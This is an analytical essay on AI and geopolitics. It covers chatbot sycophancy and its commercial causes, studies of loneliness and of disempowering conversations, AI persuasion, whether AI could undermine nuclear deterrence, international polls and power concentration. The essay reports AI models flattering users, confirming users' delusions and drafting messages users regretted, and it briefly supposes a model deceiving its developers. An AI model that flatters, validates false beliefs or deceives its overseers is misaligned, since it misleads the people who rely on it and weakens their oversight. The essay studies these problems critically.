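OpenAI had already shown how customer ratings can produce flattery. On 25 April 2025 it updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. The new version praised almost anything users told it, including bad business ideas and decisions to stop taking medication. Users posted examples online, and OpenAI began withdrawing the update within four days.

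OpenAI later explained that it had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which weakened the signal that had limited flattery. Some expert testers had felt that the model was slightly off, but users in small-scale tests seemed to like it, and the company released it.

In August 2025 OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5, which it had trained to flatter less. Many users protested because they regarded GPT-4o as a companion, and within days OpenAI restored it for paying customers. GPT-4o stayed in ChatGPT until February 2026.

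Public complaints in April led to a correction much faster than any court or election has. But those users were complaining about flattery so crude that it was funny. Participants in the study by Cheng and colleagues did not find the flattering chatbot worse, so they would have had no reason to complain. The protests in August show that customers can also push a company back towards a model it was trying to replace.

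### Time with a chatbot and loneliness

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a four-week randomised trial by researchers from OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. They asked 981 people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day, and randomly assigned each person a mode (text, neutral voice or emotionally engaging voice) and a type of topic (personal, impersonal or freely chosen).

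People who spent more time with the chatbot each day ended the trial lonelier, more dependent on it and less sociable, even after adjusting for their starting levels. But the researchers did not assign how long people used it, so people whose month was going badly may have used it more for that reason. Loneliness fell slightly on average over the four weeks, but every group used a chatbot, so the chatbot may not have caused that change either.

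Random assignment lets the trial measure the effects of the chatbot's design. People used the engaging voice for 6.2 minutes a day, the neutral voice for 5.6 and text for 4.4. Allowing for time spent, users of either voice were less lonely and less dependent than users of text, though this advantage shrank or disappeared with heavy use. A more engaging product is therefore not always more harmful. Most participants used the chatbot very little and reported hardly any dependence, so the trial provides little evidence about people who talk to one for hours.

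### What happens in real conversations

In *Who's in Charge?*, Anthropic's researchers (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) used AI to classify 1.5 million conversations that the company's customers had with Claude during one week in December 2025. They looked for conversations that could lead users to form false beliefs, make moral judgements that were not really their own, or act in ways that did not fit their values.

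Severe cases were rare. The most common, a severe risk of false beliefs, appeared in about one in 1,300 conversations. In some of these, Claude confirmed users' beliefs that they were prophets or that spies were following them. In about one in 5,600 conversations, there were signs that users had acted against their own values on Claude's advice. Some had sent a partner or relative messages that Claude had written and regretted it at once. Moderate or severe risks appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in fewer than 1% of those about software.

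Because people have many conversations, the rate per person can be much higher than the rate per conversation. If conversations with a severe risk of false beliefs were spread evenly across users, 56% of people who start three conversations a day, or about 1,100 a year, would have at least one within a year. These conversations are probably concentrated among a much smaller number of vulnerable people, but Sharma and colleagues studied each conversation separately and could not check this.

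They also examined more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated. The share with moderate or severe risks rose between late 2024 and late 2025, though this may partly reflect changes in who gave ratings. Users approved of risky conversations more often than average. They approved less often if they had come to regret an action, but still more often than average if they had adopted a false belief, presumably because they had not noticed the error.

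More reassuringly, one of the models Anthropic uses to score answers during training neither strongly rewarded nor strongly discouraged this behaviour, so Anthropic's training did not fully reproduce its customers' preference for it. The study shares two of its four authors with *Gradual Disempowerment*, so it is not an independent check on that theory, though it is unlikely to have been written to flatter Anthropic.

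### AI against expert persuaders

Companies or their clients could also use AI to deliberately change people's minds. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, had people in Britain discuss a policy with an AI model or a human persuader and measured how much their agreement changed on a 100-point scale. The human persuaders included elite debaters, among them four world champions, who chose the topics, prepared for about eight hours and could win £1,000.

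| Persuader | Average shift in agreement (points) |
|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 |
| Elite debaters after coaching on the AI's methods | 9.7 |
| AI | About 13 |

AI won mainly because it could write more. Its messages averaged 294 words and appeared almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When the researchers limited AI to human speed and length, it did no better than the coached debaters. The number of checkable claims in a conversation was a better predictor of its persuasiveness than the number of accurate claims. Participants were almost completely unable to tell who had given them false information.

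In a separate test, people could donate part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. AI raised the average donation by 21 pence, and professional fundraisers raised it by 7 pence.

Hackenburg and colleagues point out that even if both sides in a campaign can use the best AI, its developer could influence the result by deciding which positions the AI will argue for. This matters because a few companies own most of the computing power. But the experiments paid people to finish a conversation that typically lasted 14 minutes, whereas a campaign would first have to get voters to talk to the AI.

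### Advertising in chatbots

Advertising gives companies a direct reason to keep people talking to their chatbots. In February 2026 OpenAI began testing advertisements in ChatGPT for American adults on its free and cheapest paid plans. OpenAI said that the advertisements would appear separately from the answers and would not influence them, and that it would not show users' conversations to advertisers. Since December 2025 Meta has used what people tell its AI assistant to choose which advertisements they see on Facebook and Instagram. Google shows advertisements with its AI search results. Anthropic said in February 2026 that Claude would not carry advertisements.

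No published study has yet shown whether advertising changes what these models tell people. OpenAI's promise would rule out paid recommendations, the most obvious abuse, but it would not stop the company from making ChatGPT more engaging so that people see more advertisements. A company that charges a flat subscription has less reason to want long conversations, because each one uses computing power. But it still wants customers to renew their subscriptions, which flattery also encourages.

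### Evidence on the other side

AI can also improve people's judgement. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, published in *Science* in 2024, Costello, Pennycook and Rand had a model talk with 2,190 Americans and argue against a conspiracy theory each of them believed. Their belief fell by about 20% on average and had not risen again two months later. AI's ability to supply many relevant facts may explain both this result and its success against debaters. Hackenburg and colleagues note that AI can also talk people into conspiracy theories, so its effect on judgement depends on what the company or its client wants.

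Competition gives companies some reason to make their models accurate. Customers can switch models easily, and a business that uses AI to check contracts or write software soon notices if the AI praises bad work. This probably protects people well where they can see mistakes, but it protects them poorly in politics or in arguments with a spouse, where flattery feels like good advice and nobody corrects the answer. In those cases, a more honest company might lose customers to a more agreeable one.

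### From a conversation to a lasting loss

The argument about gradual disempowerment depends on much more than these effects. So many people would have to lose the ability or desire to reflect that their society made different choices, and the loss would have to last so long that later generations could not reverse it.

The one study that followed people for most of a year suggests that single conversations do not do this. When Hackenburg and colleagues questioned participants again after five to ten months, the effect of AI had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. They could no longer detect the effect of human persuaders, and they detected no effect on a new decision about donating.

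Repeated conversations might sustain the effect. If it faded at a constant rate to that level over ten months, about 83% of it would remain after one month, when another conversation could renew it. But the researchers followed up only once, so most of the effect may have vanished within days. People also hear opposing arguments, whose effects may cancel out.

Even permanent changes of opinion would not prove that judgement had declined, since people also change their minds for good reasons. A better test would assign at least part of the difference in use at random, then follow heavy and light users for years to see whether they still notice errors, seek out people who disagree with them and revise their views. No one has yet done this. There is good evidence that companies profit from flattery and fair evidence that it harms judgement in the short term, but almost none that it would make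 a free society incapable of correcting itself.

### What China does differently

Chinese companies also compete for users' attention, and Cheng and colleagues' tests included models from DeepSeek and Alibaba. But China's government has acted more directly against emotional dependence. Its national rules on human-like AI services took effect on 15 July 2026. The *South China Morning Post* reported that month that ByteDance and Alibaba would disable custom human-like agents because of the rules.

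The draft China's internet regulator published in December 2025 barred companies from designing such services to replace social contact, control users psychologically or make them dependent. It also required them to remind users to take a break after two hours of continuous use. The United States has no comparable national law. Since January 2026, California has required operators of companion chatbots to remind users they know to be minors, every three hours, that they should take a break and that they are not talking to a human.

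Chinese users may therefore be better protected against dependence. However, the same draft required companies to train these services on material that reflected "core socialist values" and banned content that endangered national security. Such a service could not manipulate lonely users for profit, but it would still have to keep them away from some political questions, as other Chinese chatbots do.

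Commercial pressure mainly makes people less willing to question themselves, while state censorship limits what they can question and with whom. For now, commercial pressure leaves more room for reflection. Americans can read studies of the harm, some by the companies' own staff, and switch to another model, sue or vote for regulation. Chinese users can close a flattering chatbot but cannot avoid the censor so easily, and they face commercial pressure as well.

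Commercial influence on judgement is thus mostly a danger that both countries share. It still counts somewhat more against an American lead, because the case for that lead relies on citizens' ability to correct mistakes, which China's political system uses much less. The difference between the countries would shrink further if an American government could tell the few leading companies which positions their models should argue for.

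## Models of whether an AI lead could defeat nuclear deterrents

Courts, voters and uncooperative companies can restrain an American president at home. The strongest restraint from abroad is Russia's and China's ability to destroy American cities even after an American nuclear attack. If AI took that ability away, no other country could stop the United States from imposing its will.

### What a second strike protects

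Second-strike capability is a state's ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons after a first attack. In Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), the political scientist James Fearon uses North Korea to show how much this capability limits a stronger state. North Korea has 7% of the American population and a tiny economy. Before nuclear weapons existed, such a country would have been nearly helpless against a determined great power unless it had a powerful ally. Yet the United States can neither safely invade North Korea nor make it give up its nuclear weapons.

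Fearon compares conventional war to wrestling, where the bigger, stronger side wins, and a nuclear crisis to an auction, where each side bids by accepting more risk of nuclear war. A weak state that cares more about the outcome can outbid a strong one. A second-strike capability therefore protects a country's territory and government much better than its trade or influence abroad.

Only nine countries have nuclear weapons, but they can protect others, as the two superpowers did during the Cold War. If only one country still had a working deterrent, the countries it threatened could not rely on another nuclear power for protection.

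Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani asked in *Foreign Affairs* in 2025 whether AI would end mutual assured destruction, the condition in which neither side can attack without suffering devastating retaliation. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, they described three ways to end it. An attacker could destroy all of a rival's weapons at once in a "splendid first strike", cut the links through which leaders order retaliation, or shoot down the missiles that survive. They think AI could help with each, but probably not enough.

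### How AI might find hidden weapons

Russia and China carry some of their missiles on large trucks. American satellites and other sensors probably collect more data on these launchers than analysts can study, and China parades its launchers in public, so an AI model trained to find them would have plenty of images to learn from. The model would not have to locate each truck exactly, because a nuclear warhead destroys everything in a wide area. Narrowing the search would let the attacker use many fewer warheads.

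The defender has cheap countermeasures that don't require good AI. It can hang netting over roads, build dummy launchers and drive the real ones faster. In a crisis it could also attack satellites to create gaps in coverage, although the other side might take that as the start of a war.

Submarines are harder to find. Seawater blocks radar and distorts sound, and nuclear-powered submarines are so quiet that they have collided underwater. AI might combine data from sonar, magnetic sensors, underwater drones and satellite searches for faint wakes to locate them. But most underwater drones have limited endurance, sensors in hostile waters are vulnerable to sabotage, and a defender can play recordings of a submarine through underwater loudspeakers as decoys. One missed submarine might carry up to 200 warheads, according to Winter-Levy.

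He also writes that from the 1960s to the 1980s, the US Navy was good at tracking Soviet submarines, which were noisier than American ones and had to pass through narrow waters between Greenland, Iceland and Britain. The Soviet Union was slow to adapt, but the American advantage never came close to allowing a splendid first strike.

### Interfering with the order to retaliate

Hacking is the hardest threat to assess. The American system for commanding nuclear forces has more than 150 parts, including satellites, radars and command posts. AI might find a weakness in it that lets an attacker delay a launch order, which might give the attacker time to destroy more of the weapons.

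The parts of a nuclear command network use different frequencies and software, and some barely use digital technology. Some command bunkers are about 700 metres underground, too deep for a nuclear weapon to destroy. An attacker cannot rehearse on the real network, because the intrusion might look like the beginning of an attack.

Even a completely successful attack might not prevent retaliation. British submarines carry a sealed letter from the prime minister, which the commander opens if he concludes that the country has been destroyed. The Soviet Union built a system called Dead Hand to launch its missiles if its leaders were dead.

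### Golden Dome

A missile from Russia or China would reach the United States in about half an hour, and its warheads would travel among decoys at about 20 times the speed of sound. AI could help to predict their paths and tell warheads from decoys, but it would need reliable data on the decoys, which rivals have good reason to hide or falsify. According to War on the Rocks' *Golden Dome Is Technologically and Financially Infeasible*, the United States has spent over $500 billion on missile defence in about seven decades. The country has never shown that it can intercept even one long-range missile or warhead under the conditions of a nuclear attack.

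In January 2025 President Trump ordered a shield, later named Golden Dome, against every kind of missile attack. El Cronista's *Golden Dome’s first mission by 2028* reports that the much more modest first stage should deter an attack on American leaders or a limited attack by a country such as North Korea, mostly using equipment the Pentagon already owns. A second stage, due in 2035, would add directed-energy weapons and new sensors. General Michael Guetlein, who runs the programme, estimates the cost at $185 billion through 2035. The Congressional Budget Office put the cost of a shield that fully met Trump's order at $1.2 trillion over 20 years. Congress had provided about $22.9 billion by April 2026.

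Interceptors in orbit would be the greatest departure from existing defences. *Golden Dome could require thousands of missile interceptors in orbit* (Scoles, 2026) describes a constellation that does not yet exist. On 1 December 2026 the Russian newspaper Kommersant relayed a Bloomberg report that the Pentagon had dropped SpaceX and two other companies from the contest to write its control software, after poor results in the first phase. SpaceX is still working on other parts of Golden Dome.

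Money may be a greater obstacle than software. The Insider, another Russian outlet, cites a Congressional Budget Office estimate that the orbiting interceptors could cost over $700 billion, and says Guetlein would abandon them if they proved too expensive. Trump has asked for $18 billion more for Golden Dome through a party-line budget bill, which Democrats can block starting in January. According to Aviation Week's *Golden Dome Faces Budget Uncertainty Amid Growth* (2026), Guetlein warned that the whole effort would probably end without additional funding.

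### The arithmetic of a disarming strike

Suppose a country has 300 warheads and an attacker has a 99% chance of destroying each one. On average, three survive. If the outcomes are independent, the chance of destroying all 300, and so disarming the country, is 0.99^300, or about 5%.

In practice, the outcomes would not be independent. Ten warheads on one submarine survive or sink together, and a decoy that fools one sensor may fool every sensor that runs the same software. Every row of the table assumes that an average of 99% of warheads are destroyed, leaving three. The last column adds a missile defence with an independent 90% chance of stopping each surviving warhead, far better than any the United States has demonstrated.

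| Assumption | Chance that none survives | Survivors if the strike fails | Chance that none lands, with missile defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 independent warheads | 5% | Usually one to six | 74% |
| 30 launchers with 10 warheads each | 74% | At least 10 | 82% |
| Nine times in ten the attack destroys everything; otherwise it destroys 90% | 90% | About 30 | 90% |

Shared failures make complete success more likely, because they concentrate the surviving warheads in fewer attacks, but they also make a failed attack much worse. Missile defence helps most when a few warheads survive and hardly helps when a shared error leaves 30, since about three would still land. The defence could also have a shared failure if one decoy fooled every interceptor.

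*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) offers a formula for when a first strike pays. If π is the chance of complete success, D the damage from retaliation and I the cost of the attack, the prize must be worth more than

(I + (1 − π)D) / π.

Leaving out I, a 5% chance of success requires a prize worth 19 times the damage from retaliation, while a 90% chance requires one worth only a ninth of it. But the formula treats retaliation with three warheads as being as bad as retaliation with 30, and strategists disagree about whether it is. Winter-Levy says most academics think losing even a few cities would make victory meaningless, while American policy has long treated losing two cities as very different from losing 20. The academic view seems right for a president considering an attack in peacetime, but a president who believed a nuclear war was about to start anyway might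 care a great deal about how many cities would be lost.

He would also have to trust the 99% figure. A tester needs about 300 successes in a row to be 95% confident that a system fails less than 1% of the time, because a system with a 1% failure rate would pass that test only 5% of the time. The United States could practise tracking Chinese submarines in peacetime, but it could not be sure that it had found them all.

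### The dispute over counterforce

A counterforce attack targets an enemy's nuclear weapons rather than its cities. Even before the recent advances in AI, Lieber and Press argued in *The New Era of Counterforce* (2017) that technology was making such attacks more feasible. States have protected their weapons by hardening and hiding them, but Lieber says that more accurate missiles have made hardening less effective and better remote sensing has made hiding less effective. Lieber and Press recommend that the United States improve its counterforce weapons and avoid cutting its arsenal. In *Correspondence* (2019), Snyder and Pelopidas objected that Lieber and Press had given no technically valid reason to think that American missile submarines were becoming vulnerable.

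*An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (Pimpale, 2026) makes the strongest recent case for counterforce. Pimpale argues that disarming strikes have been too expensive rather than physically impossible. If a missile costs $1 million and the interceptor to stop it costs $10 million, the side with the missiles can always afford to build more. He thinks that by the mid-2030s AI could make military hardware ten times cheaper or better for the leading country. That country could then cover the oceans with radar satellites, laser sensors and drones, and put tens of thousands of interceptors in orbit. He adds that accurate, low-yield warheads might cut the deaths caused by a first strike from millions to tens of thousands, which would weaken the moral taboo against one.

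Pimpale's evidence supports a saving smaller than tenfold. At two American rocket companies, research, administration and sales make up about half to two thirds of spending. If AI reduced those costs to nothing, the rockets would cost a third to half as much, so the $10 million interceptor would still cost more than $3 million. A tenfold reduction would also require production costs to fall by 70% to 80%. Pimpale expects part of that fall, because engineers and expensive components account for some production costs, but factories, materials and tests would also have to become much cheaper.

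Edward Geist, a researcher at the RAND Corporation, doubts that more sensors would settle the matter. He argues that combining so much incomplete and misleading data may be computationally intractable, however good the AI. According to Perry World House's *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence*, Geist also thinks AI may act as a "fog of war machine" by making deception more effective. Winter-Levy is not sure that combining the data is strictly intractable. Geist's claim about deception requires a weaker assumption than his claim about intractability, because a defender only has to make the attacker doubt what it sees.

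Fearon adds that no intelligence can predict a coin toss without the relevant information, so an attacker could not predict patrol routes that a commander picks at random in private. Even if a missile shield became perfect, a desperate state could smuggle nuclear devices into the attacker's cities, much as criminals smuggle drugs. A sceptic can reply that superintelligence would find methods nobody has thought of. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) compares people guessing at the limits of superintelligence to gorillas wondering how humans might defeat them. The comparison is a good reason for humility, but it doesn't establish how likely deterrents are to fail. Fearon also points out that if AI did confer godlike powers, nobody could safely trust even their own government with them.

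The most dangerous case is a sudden advance, in which the leader turns better AI into military capability faster than its rivals can adapt, and their deterrents fail. Rivals would notice thousands of new satellites, but Winter-Levy points out that they might not notice if the United States became much better at analysing data it already had. Armies usually take years to adopt new technology, which reduces the danger but does not remove it. Even with the capability to defeat a deterrent, a president would have to order the attack, and Truman did not order one on the Soviet Union when only the United States had the bomb.

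### Deterrence by sabotage

If rivals expect to lose their deterrents, they have a reason to act before that happens. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, published in March 2025, Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed using this incentive to create stability. Under "mutual assured AI malfunction", each government would hold back from seeking dominance through AI because it would expect its rivals to sabotage the project. The rivals might begin with spying and covert interference in training, then move to open cyberattacks and finally bomb data centres. The threat would let other countries check American power before the United States had a decisive advantage.

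Mutual assured destruction depends on a much clearer signal than mutual sabotage of AI projects does. Everybody can recognise a nuclear attack, whereas a training run that leads to superintelligence may look like an ordinary one. Nuclear retaliation also only has to hurt the attacker, but sabotage has to stop the rival's project. Rendall and colleagues doubt that cyberattacks would be enough, and find it hard to imagine China or the United States bombing a nuclear-armed rival over an activity that appears harmless. Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney argued in April 2025 that mutual sabotage probably would not work.

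The threat would be more credible if the danger were obvious. Rendall and colleagues note that the United States accepted a risk of nuclear war in the Cuban missile crisis, and think a state might do so again if a rival's AI were visibly and rapidly improving itself. The threat's credibility also depends on what China's leaders expect. IAPS's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* lists as a premise that they foresee near-total disempowerment, meaning that the Party would lose power or China would cease to be a great power. If they regard superintelligence as science fiction, they have no reason to risk a war over it.

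Miles Brundage, writing in the same volume as Fearon, prefers threats against states that break agreed safety standards. Governments would then at least know what they must not do. But unlike sabotage, this approach would first require the United States and China to agree on standards and on ways to check compliance.

### Dangers that do not require success

Fear of a disarming strike can cause a war even if the strike would fail. A state that doubts its second-strike capability may adopt launch on warning, which means firing when sensors report an attack, before any warhead lands. Submarines close to the coast could shorten the time to decide whether to fire. Pimpale says a missile on a low trajectory could travel 2,000 km in ten minutes. Officials would have to decide in that time whether the alarm was real. They might take advice from AI models like those that never made a concession in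 Payne's simulated crises.

*Against racing to AGI* (2025) warns that nuclear powers on such alert would have to take increasingly ambiguous signs of attack seriously. Some precautions carry their own risks. Trucks that drive faster have more accidents, and a government that fears losing contact with its forces may let junior officers decide when to launch.

A smaller nuclear power might also strike first because it expects to lose its weapons. Defense Priorities, an American think tank, describes a common worry that such states would "go early and go massively" in a crisis. This can happen even if neither side wants war, because each knows that the other is afraid and may act on that fear.

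A safer response is to build more weapons. If an attack has a 99% chance of destroying each warhead, independently of the others, then having 600 warheads instead of 300 reduces the chance that none survives from 5% to 0.24%. But rivals may respond in turn, and some new weapons make crises harder to manage. Russia is developing Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo that could bypass missile defences. Fearon links it to Russian worries about American missile defence and to the American withdrawal from the treaty that limited it.

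In the earlier formula, these dangers add to r, the risk of catastrophe from racing. If nervous nuclear powers accounted for three percentage points of r, they would use up more than a quarter of the 11.1% that a gap of 40 points allowed, even if AI never made a disarming strike possible.

### Whether a Chinese lead would threaten American forces

The figures below are the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute's estimates of the three largest nuclear arsenals in January 2025. They exclude retired warheads. "Deployed" warheads are those placed on missiles or located at bases with operational forces.

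| Country | Warheads in military stockpile | Deployed |
|---|---|---|
| Russia | 4,309 | 1,718 |
| United States | 3,700 | 1,770 |
| China | 600 | 24 |

China's total has probably grown since then, and the Pentagon expects it to pass 1,000 by 2030. The last treaty that limited American and Russian long-range weapons expired in February 2026.

These numbers make the United States much harder to disarm. If each warhead's survival were independent of the others, an attacker seeking an even chance of destroying them all would have to reduce each one's chance of surviving to about 1 in 870 for China's stockpile, or 1 in 5,300 for America's. But the contest would mainly be over launchers, where the United States also has an advantage. About half of its deployed warheads are on submarines, which can reach the open ocean directly from either coast. Chinese submarines generally stay closer to home,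 which makes them easier for China to protect but leaves American forces a smaller area to search. A Chinese breakthrough in tracking truck-mounted nuclear missiles would not help against the United States, which has none.

An American lead would therefore probably threaten China's deterrent before an equal Chinese lead threatened America's. This narrows the difference in danger between the two leads. Unchecked American power becomes more likely in a US-led transition, and a Chinese lead becomes less dangerous because American nuclear weapons would still protect the United States from conquest. They would protect Taiwan and other partners less reliably, since a US president might not risk American cities for them.

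Russia complicates any American attempt to escape retaliation. The Washington think tank CNAS (2025) describes a nuclear order with three main powers instead of two. An American president who used many of his warheads to disarm China would still face more than 1,700 deployed Russian ones. To be free of foreign deterrence, he would have to disarm both countries at about the same time.

On present evidence, deterrents are likely to survive a gradual AI lead by either country. If they do, a lead would not be decisive abroad and racing would be much less urgent, but Americans would still face dangers from their own government.

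## Surveys, forecasts and direct comparisons of the two leaderships

If other countries' nuclear deterrents survive, the United States will need those countries' cooperation for much of what it might do with a lead in AI, including forming Amodei's coalition of democracies. Polls give some idea of how willingly those countries would cooperate. Some writers have guessed how likely AI is to lead to lasting autocracy, or asked whether a Chinese lead would be much worse than an American one.

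### Whom people trust to regulate AI

Pew Research Center's *How People Around the World View AI* (2025) asked people in 25 countries whether they trusted the European Union, the United States and China to regulate AI effectively. Pew interviewed 28,333 adults outside the United States between 8 January and 26 April 2025, according to Axios' *Americans lead the world in AI anxiety* (2025). The table gives the median country's result.

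| Regulator | Trust | Do not trust |
|---|---|---|
| European Union | 53% | 34% |
| United States | 37% | 48% |
| China | 27% | 60% |

Americans were divided about their own country, with 44% trusting it and 47% not. Republicans were much more trusting (54%) than Democrats (36%).

Few respondents probably knew much about AI rules in all three places, and their answers mostly followed their general opinion of each one. In Turkey, 57% of people who liked the United States trusted it to regulate AI, compared with 12% of those who disliked it. The poll is therefore better evidence about the reputation of the United States than about its AI policy, and that reputation has since become much worse.

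### How opinion changed by 2026

Schulman, Silver and colleagues (2026), in *People in Many Countries Now View China More Positively Than the U.S*, report Pew's survey of 42,151 adults in 36 countries between 8 February and 13 May 2026. Pew has asked the same questions every year since 2023 in 20 of these countries, with these median results:

| Share of adults with | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
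| A favourable view of the United States | 58% | 54% | 48% | 36% |
| A favourable view of China | 32% | 33% | 38% | 46% |
| Confidence in the US president | 54% | 47% | 32% | 21% |
| Confidence in Xi Jinping | 19% | 19% | 25% | 31% |

In 2025 the United States led China by ten points in general favourability and by the same margin in trust to regulate AI. A year later it trailed China by ten points in favourability. If trust on AI still follows general opinion, the United States has probably lost that lead too.

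Other polls also put China ahead of the United States. The Democracy Perception Index, which the research firm Nira Data produces for the Alliance of Democracies Foundation, scores countries from −100% to +100%. The 2026 edition covers about 94,000 people in 98 countries, according to Aris (2026), in *Global democracy perception of US collapses, behind Russia and China*. Cyprus Mail's *Global perceptions of US fall below Russia under Trump, survey finds* (2026) reports scores of −16% for the United States, −11% for Russia and +7% for China. Two years earlier, the American score was +22%. China's score also fell, from +14% in 2025 (ScienceBlog, 2025). In Gallup's 2025 ratings, median approval was 36% for China and 31% for the United States, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *China Now Outranks the United States in Global Favorability*.

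Nira Data interviewed people between 19 March and 21 April (Free Malaysia Today's *Global perceptions of US fall below Russia under Trump*, 2026), a bad time for the United States. The bombing of Iran had begun a few weeks earlier, and Trump had dropped his tariff threat over Greenland about two months earlier. Respondents named the United States as the greatest threat to the world more often than any country except Russia and Israel (Kiprinform's *Global views of the U.S. fall below Russia in Democracy Perception Index*).

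### What popularity can tell us

A country's popularity is weak evidence of how it would use a decisive advantage. The American score in the Democracy Perception Index fell by 38 points in two years, while the Constitution and the reach of the armed forces hardly changed. The drop mostly reflected reactions to one president's decisions. Those decisions matter if he is in office during the transition, but the score might recover just as quickly under his successor.

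People also judge the two countries on very different experience. In 17 middle-income countries, a median of 75% told Pew that the United States interferes a great deal or a fair amount in other countries' affairs, and 45% said this of China. The gap is consistent with America's record of intervention, but also with China's shorter reach, since few people in Kenya or Brazil have seen how China uses overwhelming power.

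The United States was more popular than China in only six of the 36 countries Pew surveyed, and four of those were neighbours of China: Japan, South Korea, the Philippines and India. In Japan, 50% had a favourable view of the United States and 11% of China. America's own neighbours preferred China, by 44% to 33% in Canada and 59% to 40% in Mexico. This suggests that people worry most about whichever power can reach them, and that China would become less popular if its reach grew. The pattern has large exceptions. Malaysia, for example, preferred China by 75% to 19% despite their maritime dispute.

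State control of the media may also distort the results. Democracy Without Borders warns that where the state restricts the press, people who rate their own country favourably may be repeating what the state has told them. Their views of foreign countries could be shaped in the same way, but press restrictions cannot explain the results in Canada or Sweden.

Across the 36 countries, a median of 39% thought the American government respects its people's personal freedoms, compared with 26% for the Chinese government. But the American figure has fallen steeply since 2021. In Sweden, for example, it fell from 61% to 27%.

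The popularity of the United States affects whether other countries will cooperate with it. Governments in a US-led coalition of democracies must be able to defend their membership to voters, and in 2026 only 25% of Dutch adults and 27% of German adults had a favourable view of the United States. If allies refuse to join, Washington has to either lead alone or pressure them, and either would make an American-led outcome worse for everyone else.

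### How likely a small group is to take control

Solving alignment, or making AI reliably do what its operators want, would not remove the danger of a takeover by a few people. *Extreme power concentration* points out that it would give those operators immense power. *Concentration risk is probably more important than alignment* puts the chance that present trends lead to a stable autocracy at more than 50%. It uses a simulation of how fast AI displaces workers, in which it becomes too late to intervene around 2027. Its author expects to be wrong in specific ways and invites criticism of the assumptions.

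Any such number is a guess, even when it comes from a simulation, because there are no past cases to check it against. Dividing the danger into routes and steps makes disagreements easier to locate, but small differences in judgement about each step multiply. If a route requires four steps and each has a 50% chance, the whole route has a chance of about 6% (0.5^4). If each step has a 65% chance, the whole route has a chance of about 18%.

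*The easiest pathway to control is through executive power* argues that a president in office during the transition has the best route to control. Dealing with dangerous new technology is normally the executive's job, so most officials would help a president who took control of advanced AI. He might not need to do much that was clearly illegal until it was too late to stop him.

The danger of autocracy counts against an American lead only when the autocracy arises under that lead. Advocates of racing want to prevent the other danger, that an autocracy overtakes the democracies, and the formula already includes it in the chance that China leads. Suppose, for illustration, that a small group takes control in a quarter of the cases in which the United States leads. If its rule is as bad as a Chinese-led outcome, the gap of 40 points in the original example shrinks to 30.

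### Whether a Chinese lead would be much worse

One argument for worrying less about a Chinese lead starts from the Communist Party's fear of losing control, which Victor Shih, an expert on China's political system, has discussed on Dwarkesh Patel's podcast. A party that puts its own power first should see an uncontrollable AI as a rival and try hard to stop it, so the argument is stronger the more the Party cares about power.

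Some of China's behaviour suggests that its government is not determined to win the AI race at any cost. It turned away Nvidia's H200 chips after Washington agreed to let the company sell them, and it has publicised court rulings that protect workers whose employers want to replace them with AI. But refusing American chips also helps Chinese chipmakers, which may matter more in a long race than having the chips now, and protecting jobs is sensible for any government that fears unrest.

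Leaders who want to stop dangerous AI also need accurate information to do so. In January 2020, police in Wuhan reprimanded the doctor Li Wenliang for warning colleagues about the disease later named Covid-19. A Chinese engineer who found that a model was deceiving its developers would have to report it privately to superiors who might not want to hear it. American employees can go to the press or to Congress, although secrecy rules would limit them if the government took over the work.

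Shih's point is about loss of control, which the formula assumes is equally likely whichever country leads, but the likelihood may differ between them. If an American-led outcome is worth 80 and a Chinese-led one 40, the two leads are equally good only if China is twice as likely to keep control of its AI. A smaller difference would narrow the gap but not close it. If China kept control 90% of the time and the United States 80%, the expected values would be 36 for a Chinese lead and 64 for an American one.

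There is a fair case that safety work would go better under American leadership. Most research on how AI could escape control has come from Western countries. China is also behind, so any lead it took would probably be narrow, and both countries would hurry. The United States is more likely to have a long lead, which would give it time to be cautious. However, American companies' nearest competitors are each other, and a two-year lead over China does not help a company that is only seven weeks ahead of an American rival. In February 2026 Anthropic weakened its pledge to pause when its safeguards are inadequate, so that it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

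### What life might be like under a permanent Chinese lead

If AI stays under control and the Chinese Communist Party rules indefinitely, repression might ease, because a government that nobody could overthrow would have less reason to fear protest. Advanced AI might also help central planners avoid disasters like the Great Leap Forward. Most people could then be rich and healthy, and perhaps freer in daily life than Chinese citizens are now.

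Historically, secure dictatorships have seldom relaxed their control, and Xu found in a study of Chinese counties that better surveillance led to more arrests and fewer public goods. Even if a dictatorship allowed criticism, that freedom would be worth less than it is in a democracy, because the criticism could not change the government.

Aschenbrenner's argument from error correction is stronger, because it would hold even if the Party treated people well. Over recent centuries, people have come to think that slaves, women and religious minorities deserve equal rights, usually after someone defended an idea that most people found absurd. A comfortable but intellectually closed society could miss later changes of this kind. The difference lies in institutions rather than culture, since Taiwan shares much of China's cultural heritage and is now a liberal democracy.

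This argument depends on the United States staying open and pluralistic through the transition. If a small group controlled the country's future, how much anyone learned would depend on that group's willingness to listen, and it is hard to see why a few Americans would be much better at listening than a few members of the Communist Party.

### A passing administration and a lasting state

Much of the recent evidence against an American lead comes from one presidency. Defenders of a US-led transition reply that critics confuse an administration with the state, since American governments change often while a Chinese leader can stay for life. Pew's figures offer some support for this view, as confidence in the American president fell from 47% to 32% in the year Trump replaced Biden.

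The reply applies better to Americans than to foreigners. Courts, states and elections protect Americans whoever is president, but American conduct abroad has changed less from one administration to the next. The US embargo on Cuba has lasted more than 60 years, and presidents of both parties tried to overthrow foreign governments during the Cold War.

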